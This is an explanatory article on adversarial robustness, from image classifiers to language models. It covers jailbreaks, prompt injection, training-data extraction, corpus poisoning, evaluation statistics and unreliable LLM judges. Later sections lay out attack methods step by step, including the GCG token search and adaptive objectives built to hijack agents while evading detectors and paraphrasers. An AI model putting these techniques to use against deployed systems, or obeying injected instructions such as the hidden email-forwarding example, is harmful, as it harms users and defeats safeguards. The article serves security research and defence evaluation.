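# Adversarial robustness methods for language model generation

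## What adversarial robustness means for a classifier and for a text generator

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working correctly when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers developed most of the methods for measuring and improving it on classifiers, which assign an input one of a few labels, such as "horse" for a picture or "malware" for a file. Chatbots and coding agents instead use autoregressive language models, which generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, conditioning each token on all the tokens before it. While a successful attack on a classifier produces a wrong label, an attack on a language model can make it write instructions that its developer has forbidden or recite a stranger's phone number from its training data. It is not obvious that methods developed for classifiers carry over to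 these failures.

### Small changes to an image

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses to make a model fail. The attacker usually creates it by altering an ordinary input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the standard example of a photograph that a network correctly labels "panda". Someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network labels the altered copy as something else.

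Write x for the original picture, y for its correct label, and f_θ for the network, where θ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(f_θ(x), y) grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the picture and wants the loss as high as possible while δ stays small:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

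‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the constraint describes a small region around x, called a ball. For small colour photographs, the limit ε is usually 8/255, which means the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

No formula gives the best δ for a deep network, so attackers search for it. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random δ inside the ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It then moves every pixel a fixed distance α in the harmful direction, pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, and repeats:

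$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}), y)\right)\right)$$

(Despite the word "descent" in the name, these steps increase the loss, because they descend on its negative.) Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, take ten such steps with α = 2/255 when they attack a network during training.

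Gradient attacks of this kind began with malware. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors that judge PDF files by counting keywords in them. Deleting objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding them is easy, so the simulated attacker could only increase the counts. Against a linear detector, five to ten added keywords were almost always enough. An attacker who had no access to the detector and trained a substitute on just 100 sample files did nearly as well. Neural networks at first looked much more robust, but only because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient gave the search little direction. When the team added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, it started moving again. Researchers have since kept encountering defences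 that look strong only because the attack got stuck.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce it. This got AlexNet, a leading image network at the time, to label a variety of pictures "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective. Noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large caused every digit to be misclassified. The examples also transferred between models. Among six small digit classifiers, one misclassified between 2% and 87% of the examples built against another, depending on the pair.

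An obvious response is to train on such examples. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), that was impractical at first, because producing each one took an expensive optimisation of its own. Cheap gradient steps removed the obstacle, and Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), put the defender's task in the form that the field still uses:

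$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem from above. The outer part is to find the weights that make the attacker's best result as low as possible, on average over pictures and labels drawn from the data distribution D. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, updates the weights to lower the loss on the pictures PGD found, and repeats. Danskin's theorem justifies this update by showing that the gradient of the loss at the worst-case δ is a valid direction for improving the outer objective. The theorem requires a continuously differentiable function and an exact maximum, and running PGD on a real network guarantees neither, but the adversarial loss fell consistently in the paper's experiments.

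This procedure, called adversarial training, trains the model on inputs that are optimised throughout training to make its current version fail. Researchers also developed three other tools for classifiers. Randomised smoothing runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and aggregates the results, which can support a proof that no sufficiently small change will alter the answer. Detection uses a separate check, before or alongside the model, to flag suspicious inputs. Evaluation by adaptive attack, unlike evaluation by static attack, tests a defence with an attack designed around how that defence works.

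### How far the small-perturbation problem has come

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, on every defended image classifier it accepts. Its best-known track uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with the 8/255 limit. An ordinary network classifies 94.78% of the untouched test pictures correctly and 0% of the attacked ones. The model from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* scores 44.04% under attack. In spring 2026 first place still belonged to a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, which scores 93.68% on clean pictures and 73.71% under attack. The best entry still misclassifies more than a quarter of the attacked pictures after more than a decade of work in the field, even though CIFAR-10 is a toy dataset and the threat is far milder than most real ones.

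Higher reported figures need careful interpretation. MeanSparse, a modification of the same 2024 model, reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calls it the most robust model on that basis. But when evaluators adapted the attack to the operator that MeanSparse adds, its accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified model's, and RobustBench ranks it second. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports 76.4% for another modification, but that figure comes from the paper's own attack suite, under which the unmodified model scores 74.1%, so it is not directly comparable with 73.71%.

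Making a classifier robust takes more computation and data, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. With a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation, and training the leading model took 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel finds that robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

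Scale alone probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Of the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong, they judged 727 invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed what its label named. They estimate that people would also score about 90%. The human raters were three members of the research team, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it suggests that part of the remaining shortfall comes from the benchmark. Even for images, limiting the change in each pixel to eight only approximates the requirement that the picture still show the same thing.

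### How a language model writes

Before a language model processes any text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. "Robustness" might become "robust" and "ness". Each entry has its own vector, the token embedding, and the network computes with these vectors. The network then outputs, for each entry in the vocabulary, the probability that it is the next token.

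Repeating that step gives a probability for a whole text. If x is the prompt and y₁, …, y_T are the tokens of a reply, then

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

This factorisation is exact for any probability distribution over sequences, and the model supplies the factors. If it gives the first token of a two-token reply probability 0.6, and the second token probability 0.5 given the first, the reply has probability 0.3. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the model produces an end marker.

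At each step, a language model is a classifier with a very large set of labels. An attacker could try to force a wrong next token much as they would make a classifier name the wrong animal. The difficulties arise because the input is made of tokens and the model generates text over many steps.

### What changes when the output is text

Text is discrete, so a token can only be replaced by another token, whereas a pixel can get slightly brighter. The loss has a gradient with respect to the token embeddings, but a small step along it reaches a point that corresponds to no token. Biggio and colleagues had already faced this problem with keyword counts, which are whole numbers, and proposed choosing the permitted neighbour whose change aligns best with the gradient. For text, this means estimating the effect of swapping a token with embedding e for one with embedding e′ as (e′ − e)·∇L, then trying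 the most promising swaps. The estimate is rough because a swap changes the embedding a lot and the gradient is reliable only for small changes. The search space is also large. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token string has about a million single-token changes and around 10⁹⁴ possible versions.

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe such searches as extremely inefficient and close to random search. For image classifiers, automated attacks consistently beat people at finding the worst case. For language models, they wrote, the best attacks often came from human experts, who use role-play or long conversations that are hard to express as an optimisation problem. They also point out that limiting how far an attack can change the input no longer serves its purpose, because a harmful reply is a failure whatever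 the prompt looked like.

Outputs are sequences, and this muddies the objective. An image has a correct label, so the loss is easy to write down. For a request that the developer wants the model to turn down, thousands of differently worded replies would count as a success for the attacker, and thousands of others would count as a failure. Attackers therefore optimise a stand-in. They pick a short opening in which the model agrees to help, y*₁, …, y*_k, and search for a prompt x that minimises

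$$-\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log p(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1})$$

The trick relies on the factorisation, in which each token's probability is conditioned on the tokens before it, so one early token changes the distribution of everything after it. A reply that begins by agreeing is more likely to go on to the forbidden content than one that begins with an apology. It can still turn into a refusal or something useless, so a low value of this loss does not prove that the attack worked.

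A text generator also samples its outputs, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a forbidden answer on the next. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The classifier benchmark *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) avoids this complication by generally accepting only deterministic models, since random defences often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust.

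### Four places to attack a language model

The most familiar input for an attacker to change is the user's prompt. Suppose a developer has trained a model not to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a user gets it to answer by wrapping the request in a long piece of fiction. That prompt is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce output its developer has forbidden. The attacker changes an input, as with a classifier, and the two kinds of attack are similar enough that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a dissertation, covers both image perturbations and jailbreaks. But a user writing a jailbreak has no original input to stay close to and can type anything.

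Suppose a user asks an agent, a language model connected to tools such as a browser and an email account, to compare hotel prices. One of the pages it opens contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's latest messages to an outside address. If the agent does so, the page's author has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which a model obeys instructions placed in data as if the user or developer had given them. This attacker also changes the input, but only part of it, and here the user is the victim. The output doesn't have to contain anything forbidden. Forwarding an email is acceptable when the user asks for it, but it is a failure here because the instruction came from the web page.

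Extraction means getting a model to output training text that it has memorised. During training, the weights encode some sequences closely enough for the model to reproduce them. For example, someone types the first half of a paragraph from an obscure web page, and the model completes it with the name and phone number that followed in the original. The attacker chooses the prompt only to retrieve what the weights contain. The model has predicted the next tokens very well, rather than mistaking one thing for another, and the harm was already possible when training ended. Making the model's answers stable under small changes to the prompt would not remove the phone number from the weights.

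The last target lies outside the language model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a query, and the model answers from them. Commonly, an embedding model turns the query and every document into vectors, and the software returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. A company's help-desk assistant might search an internal wiki this way. An employee with permission to edit the wiki could add a page that contains a false support number and is worded so that its vector falls close to those of questions about resetting a password. This attack is called corpus poisoning, which means adding or altering documents in a searched collection so that chosen queries retrieve them. The attacker does not change the query. For the embedding model, the planted page is an input optimised to produce a wrong result, much like the altered panda, except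 that the error is a place in a ranking instead of a label. The language model may still work as its developer intended, by answering faithfully from the document it received.

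## Stating the threat model and what counts as a failure

Testing a language model's robustness starts with a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. For an image classifier, the statement can be one sentence, such as "The attacker has the weights, may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and wants any wrong label." The statement for a language model has to be longer, and teams that write it differently can publish very different attack success rates for the same model.

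The threat model for the earlier agent, which compares hotel prices and can send email, might read like this. The attacker writes one web page that the agent will open, and controls nothing else. The attacker cannot see the weights or anything the agent writes, only whether an email arrives at an outside address. The attacker may rewrite the page up to 100 times. The attack succeeds if the agent sends an email to any address that the user did not supply. Changing any of these conditions will probably change the success rate.

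### What the attacker can see and change

An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients, retrain the model, or delete parts of it. Rando and colleagues point out that this attacker does not need to keep the model generally useful, as long as it reveals the forbidden information. Against an image classifier, the same power would make the contest pointless, since the attacker could train the classifier to be wrong. An attacker who sees only output probabilities can measure whether a change to the prompt makes the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing, and keep the changes that help. An attacker who sees only text learns much less from each attempt.

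A test need not limit attackers to text, even though real attackers often have nothing more. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that attacks with full access to the model are the strongest and so give the most accurate estimate of robustness. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Outsiders can't run these full-access attacks on commercial models. When a published attack stops working on such a model, they also can't tell whether the model has improved or the company has put a filter in front of it. The specification should therefore state whether the test covers the bare model or the whole product.

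The threat model should also state which text the attacker controls. In a jailbreak, this is the user's messages, often over a whole conversation. In an injection, it is part of a web page or an email. Any limit on attempts should come with a statement of whether the attacker can see each result and revise, because an attacker who can will gain more from a hundred attempts than one who sends a hundred prepared texts.

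### When a limit on the change makes sense

The correct label for a picture depends on the picture. If someone swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and the network's answer changes to "dog", nothing has gone wrong. The pixel limit is there to ensure, roughly, that the altered picture still shows a cat. For a picture x with label y, the requirement is

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

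The original picture determines both the correct answer and how far the attacker may go.

Now take a model that must never explain how to make a nerve agent. Write F for the set of forbidden replies and Y for the reply that the model samples. The requirement becomes

$$\Pr[\,Y \in F \mid x\,] \approx 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

This requirement doesn't refer to an original prompt. Limiting the attacker to twenty changed characters would be a useful test of whether the model still refuses when a prompt contains typing errors, but would leave out most of the prompts that matter.

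Without the limit, evaluators also lose a check on their own attacks. An attacker who can change pixels without limit can always fool an image classifier by replacing the picture, so if a defence survives such an attack, the attack code is probably faulty. Schwinn and colleagues found no equivalent check for language models. In early 2025, even unrestricted attacks needed considerable human effort to break models, so when an attack failed, evaluators could not tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

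The set F is hard to specify. Rando and colleagues point out that a prompt asking the model to repeat a harmful text produces forbidden output but gives the attacker no new information. An attacker can also split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions, so that no single reply belongs to F. Developers also forbid different things. Schwinn and colleagues note that some benchmarks count reciting copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A poor score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect the developer's policy choice.

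Prompt injection is an intermediate case between the cat and nerve agent examples. What counts as a failure, F, depends on what the user asked for but not on any original version of the attacker's web page, so limiting changes to the page would still serve no purpose.

### Failure as a probability

Because a language model samples its replies, the quantity to measure for a single prompt is the total probability of all forbidden replies:

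$$p(x) = \sum_{y \in F} p(y \mid x)$$

The sum over all possible failing replies has far too many terms to compute, so evaluators estimate the probability of failure by sampling replies and counting the failures. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When kp is small, this is close to kp, so ten attempts give the attacker almost ten times the chance of one.

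A benchmark contains many cases, each combining a scenario with a goal for the attacker, and each case i has its own probability p_i. The attack success rate after k attempts is then an average over the n cases:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

For more than one attempt, this average is lower than the result of putting the average p_i into the formula for a single p, unless all the cases are equally hard. Attacks succeed early on the easy cases, and further attempts on those cases add nothing to the rate.

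The average success rate of a single attempt is a poor predictor of what a persistent attacker will achieve. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 malicious prompts to a model at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the spread of success probabilities across prompts changed a great deal, which changed how much an attacker gained by trying again.

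### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with results from a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. With extended thinking on, where the model reasons in writing before it answers, attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed these values from Anthropic's chart.

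If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38%, after ten attempts and about 99% after a hundred. The first prediction is close to the measured value, but the second is far too high. The cases must therefore differ in difficulty, at least for the attacks in this test. A simple mixture reproduces the published numbers. If attacks never succeed in 37% of the cases and succeed on about 7.5% of attempts in the rest, the success rates are 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred.

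The 37% of cases that withstood a hundred attempts may not be safe. If attacks on them succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, the overall success rate would still be about 63% after a hundred attempts, but it would rise to about 86% after 10,000. Three points on the curve can't distinguish this possibility from complete safety, and an attacker with an automated script may well make 10,000 attempts.

The way the attacks were chosen further limits what can be concluded from the numbers. According to Anthropic's system card, the test report that accompanied the model, Gray Swan took the attacks from a competition in which thousands of expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) tried to break various models. It selected attacks that had worked on several of them. These attacks were strong, but they had not been designed for Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic expected that determined attackers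 would do better if they had time to work on specific weaknesses.

The Claude Opus 4.5 system card has one chart for instructions hidden in outside data and another that adds jailbreaks and "direct" injections, in which the user is the attacker. The 63% appears to come from the combined chart, although Anthropic's announcement labelled it as susceptibility to "prompt-injection style attacks". Anthropic later corrected errors in the benchmark's grading and, in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave Claude Opus 4.5's figure for hidden instructions alone, which was 16.5% after a hundred attempts. Extended thinking was off in that test, and turning it off had generally made earlier Claude models easier to attack, so the drop must come from the narrower scope and the new grading.

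The two system cards together contain a range of success rates for this one model. The coding, computer-use and browser figures below are for the model without extra safeguards. "Computer use" means operating a graphical interface.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Extended thinking | Success per single attempt | Cases broken after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, hidden instructions, direct injections and jailbreaks | on | 4.7% | 63.0% (100 attempts) |
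| Tool use, hidden instructions only, corrected grading | off | – | 16.5% (100 attempts) |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | on | 0.3% | 10.0% (200 attempts) |
| Computer use, first adaptive attacker | on | 0.0% | 0.0% (200 attempts) |
| Computer use, stronger adaptive attacker | on | 28.0% | 78.6% (200 attempts) |
| Web browsing, ten attack texts per scenario | on | 6.4% | 18.8% (10 attempts) |

The two computer-use rows are the most instructive. The model was the same, and its score went from perfect to poor because Gray Swan supplied a better attacker. (Anthropic thinks that real attacks would succeed less often than the 78.6% suggests, because the test scenario was simplified and the agent could always find the injected text.)

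### Why developers' numbers don't line up

In spring 2026, OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic reported that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser on 31.5% of attempts. If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that failed, 3.7% of attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, and the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 looks more than eight times as high.

That conclusion would be wrong. VentureBeat compared four developers' disclosures and found that OpenAI had tested only connectors, which link a model to outside services, and only with known attacks. Anthropic had hired professional red-teamers to find new attacks in 129 web environments, and the 31.5% is for the model with its safeguards off. Google had published no number for injection, and Meta's figures measured its protective software instead of a model.

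The red-teamers in Anthropic's test developed their attacks against the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then transferred the attacks to Claude Opus 4.8. VentureBeat's description of the attacker as adapting in real time is therefore not quite right. Anthropic acknowledges that the transferred attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Claude Opus 4.8, so 31.5% could be too low for someone attacking that model directly.

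A reported attack success rate depends as much on whether it counts attempts or environments as on the attacker. In the same browser test, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of the environments. With safeguards on, the figures fell to 0.5% of attempts and 3.9% of environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports zero successes across 129 scenarios for a later model, Opus 5, in Anthropic's own software. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 2% on similar cases.

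Scores close to 1 can make a large change look small. OpenAI's previous model had scored 0.998, so on the reading above the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about eighteenfold. On a small benchmark, a single case can change the score substantially. Anthropic's computer-use test has 14 cases, so each one moves the result by 7.1 percentage points. Adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to raise the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 50.0% to 57.1%, because a single attempt succeeded in a case where none had before.

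Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They liken violations of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. More data would not fix that trial or make 0.963 comparable with 31.5%.

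### Judges that make mistakes

A program can check whether the hotel agent sent an email, but someone has to read the reply to an attempted jailbreak to decide whether it is harmful. Tests produce many thousands of replies, so researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, to evaluate them. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count every reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when its content is harmless.

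*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from a team that includes Schwinn, checked four such judges against 6,642 human labels. The team ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. People labelled only replies that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful, and on these the four judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. Their accuracy across all replies would be higher, because most replies are plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But a reported success rate counts only flagged replies, the kind that the judges struggled to classify.

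The human labellers counted a reply as harmful if it attempted to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Counting only replies with usable instructions would have narrowed F and reduced the number of real successes.

A judge's false alarms inflate an attack's measured success rate more as the number of attempts grows. Best-of-N is an attack that sends many slightly scrambled versions of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. If the model never produces anything harmful but the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* allowed Best-of-N up to 10,000 attempts per request and found that it benefited disproportionately from false alarms. The paper proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged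 replies that people agree are harmful. If the judge reports an 80% success rate and people confirm half of a sample of flagged replies, the corrected rate is 40%. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful replies that the judge missed.

Attackers can also target the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested a range of attacks meant to manipulate judges' verdicts and found that judges remain vulnerable. Their vulnerability depends heavily on the model used as the judge and the wording of its instructions. If an attack text produces a harmful reply and also confuses the judge, the judge may count the attack as a failure.

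The subtlest fault arises when a defence resembles the judge, because both tend to miss the same harmful replies. Suppose 1,000 attacks produce 100 harmful replies, the judge flags 80 of them, and a developer uses the same judge to block every reply it flags. The 20 harmful replies that still get out are the ones the judge labels safe, so the measured attack success rate is 0% when the true rate is 2%. If a different filter blocks 95 of the 100 and the judge flags the five it misses, the measured rate is 0.5%, and the better defence ranks second. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a defence that uses the evaluator's own judge is perfectly safe by definition.

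Evaluators can reduce these problems by using a judge that is unrelated to the defence and by having people label a sample of the replies, including some that the judge marked as safe. If a program can check for failure, it is better to use that instead of a judge. Anthropic used a model to grade attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser test, but it uses a program to check attacks on later models.

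### The real problem or a simpler one

Rando and colleagues conclude that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with classifiers. They fear that another decade of work may bring little real progress. They consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassified images, because a classifier has to recognise guacamole and never mistake a cat for it, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in too many ways for anyone to define complete avoidance or test for it.

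Schwinn and colleagues largely share the diagnosis and propose working on smaller problems. A benchmark could test only whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Or a developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger, and researchers could compete to extract the key. Nobody needs to judge harm in that contest, and a successful prompt is known to exist, so any attack that fails is too weak. This restores the check that evaluators lost when they could no longer rely on a pixel limit. The team also wants researchers to use fixed versions of open models and shared leaderboards rather than test the latest commercial system.

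Schwinn and colleagues concede that this approach is less realistic. Image defences that held up against small pixel changes sometimes failed when the colours or the weather in the picture changed. In 2024, researchers found that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models. This trick was found by experimenting on real models, and a contest over hidden keys would probably not have revealed it. Testing the model alone also leaves out the filters and monitoring that commercial products add.

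Testing a deployed product also has drawbacks. A judge's errors can distort the results, which go out of date when the company updates its model, often without notice. Other researchers may be unable to repeat the experiment or tell which part of the product stopped an attack.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Rando and colleagues also recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems when the aim is scientific understanding, and they defend attacks on loosely defined targets when the aim is to expose a real danger. The better choice depends on what the result is for. A company deciding whether to release the hotel agent needs to test the whole product against people trying to break it, even if the result is out of date within months. A researcher comparing two search algorithms will learn more from the hidden key. For prompt injection, researchers can partly avoid choosing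 between a realistic test and a well-defined one, because a program can check many of the failures in a realistic setting. They can't yet do this for jailbreaks, where failure depends on what a text means.

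## Testing a defence with attacks designed against it

An attack may fail only because it was weak, especially if it was a static attack, which is fixed in advance without considering the defence. Image classifier researchers ran into this problem first, and they now expect anyone who proposes a defence to attack it with full knowledge of how it works.

### Defences that hide the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and whose inventors had argued that they withstood an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. The network still misclassified slightly altered pictures, but standard gradient searches could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to these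 defences and broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the original papers' limits on pixel changes.

One of the six defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros before the network processes it, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes in jumps, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no gradient to follow. The adapted attack uses the real encoding in the forward pass but computes the gradient through a smooth function that approximates it. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. The adapted attack cut this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

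Another defence resized and padded each picture at random, so a gradient computed for one version was wrong for the next. Here the attacker averages over many random transformations t:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(f(t(x)), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\right]$$

An attack over one defence's many random choices reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero, although the defence's inventors had dismissed such an attack as "computationally impossible". The two defences whose published claims held up under testing both used adversarial training.

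### Searching over tokens

Gradient search works poorly on text even when no defence hides the gradient. One approach is to search a continuous space, where small steps are possible, and convert the result to real tokens. The conversion can undo the progress because the nearest token may be far away. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tried two such methods on the open chat model Vicuna-7B. Neither method made the model output any of 100 harmful strings exactly.

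Their own method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), always works with real tokens and uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. It adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a forbidden request. The objective is the loss described earlier, the negative log-probability of a short opening in which the model agrees to help. Each step of the search goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions and use it, as described earlier, to estimate how the loss would change if each vocabulary entry replaced the current token.
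2. Keep the 256 entries with the lowest estimates at each position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each altered suffix to get its true loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again.

The search usually runs for 500 steps and tests 256,000 suffixes on the model to produce one attack. It got Vicuna-7B to output 88 of the 100 strings and Llama-2-7B-Chat, a more resistant model, to output 57. AutoPrompt, an older method, differs mainly in picking a single position before each step and trying swaps only there. With the same number of model runs, it got 25 strings from Vicuna-7B and 3 from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

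The loss is only a stand-in for harm, and lowering it further can weaken an attack. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four open models and tried it on others, its success rate on the others rose and then fell, while the loss on the original four kept falling. A successful suffix may also be useless in practice. According to *AdversariaLLM* (2025), some implementations find token sequences that nobody can enter as text, because the tokeniser converts the text back into different tokens.

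Attacks that use less computation are often more effective. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the computation that attacks needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. Against the open model Qwen2.5-7B, a shortened GCG needed about 400 trillion arithmetic operations. Trying ready-made jailbreak templates at random needed about 23 trillion, and after ten attempts had succeeded on 94% of requests, compared with 73% for the shortened GCG.

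### Adapting the search to the defence

Running GCG as published against a defended model is not an adaptive attack, even though it optimises a fresh suffix each time, because nothing in its objective refers to the defence. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, changed the objective for each of eight defences. Where a detector screened incoming text, they searched for a string that would both hijack the agent and look harmless to the detector:

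$$L_{\text{joint}} = \alpha L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{detect}}$$

One detector flagged 61% of the original injections. After a search for injections that would evade it, it flagged only 1% of those aimed at an agent built on Vicuna-7B and 10% of those aimed at one built on Llama3-8B. Another defence paraphrased incoming text to scramble optimised attack strings. The attackers first found a string that hijacked the agent, then a second that made the paraphraser leave the first intact. On the Llama agent, attacks succeeded in 8% of cases with an unadapted string and in 54% with the adapted pair.

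All eight defences failed in more than half of the cases. However, the models were small, the attacker had full access to both the agent and the defence, and the team tested each defence only on its own.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Seven months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using the attacks they thought most likely to work against each one. Every attack repeated the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring them against the defended system, selecting the best and updating the search.

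The gradient attack was GCG, which the team considered unreliable on text and ran against only one defence. In each session of the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model wrote a candidate attack, received the defended system's output and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. The team ran 32 sessions for each case and adjusted the model's weights to favour attacks that scored well.

The evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, rewrites selected candidates based on what happened when they were tried, and another model rates each result from 1 to 10. With only a yes or no for each result, the process would be reduced to random search. This attack could query the defended system up to 800 times per case. Finally, more than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

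The table gives the automated results. Results with a static rate come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to do office and travel tasks. The static attack was the benchmark's standard injection template. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the test of MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Group | Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undefended agent | 30% | 100% (evolutionary) |
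| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% (evolutionary) |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% (evolutionary) |
| Prompting | RPO | – | 98% (reinforcement learning), 96% (gradient) |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | – | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% (evolutionary) |
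| Separate filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% (evolutionary) |
| Separate filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% (evolutionary) |
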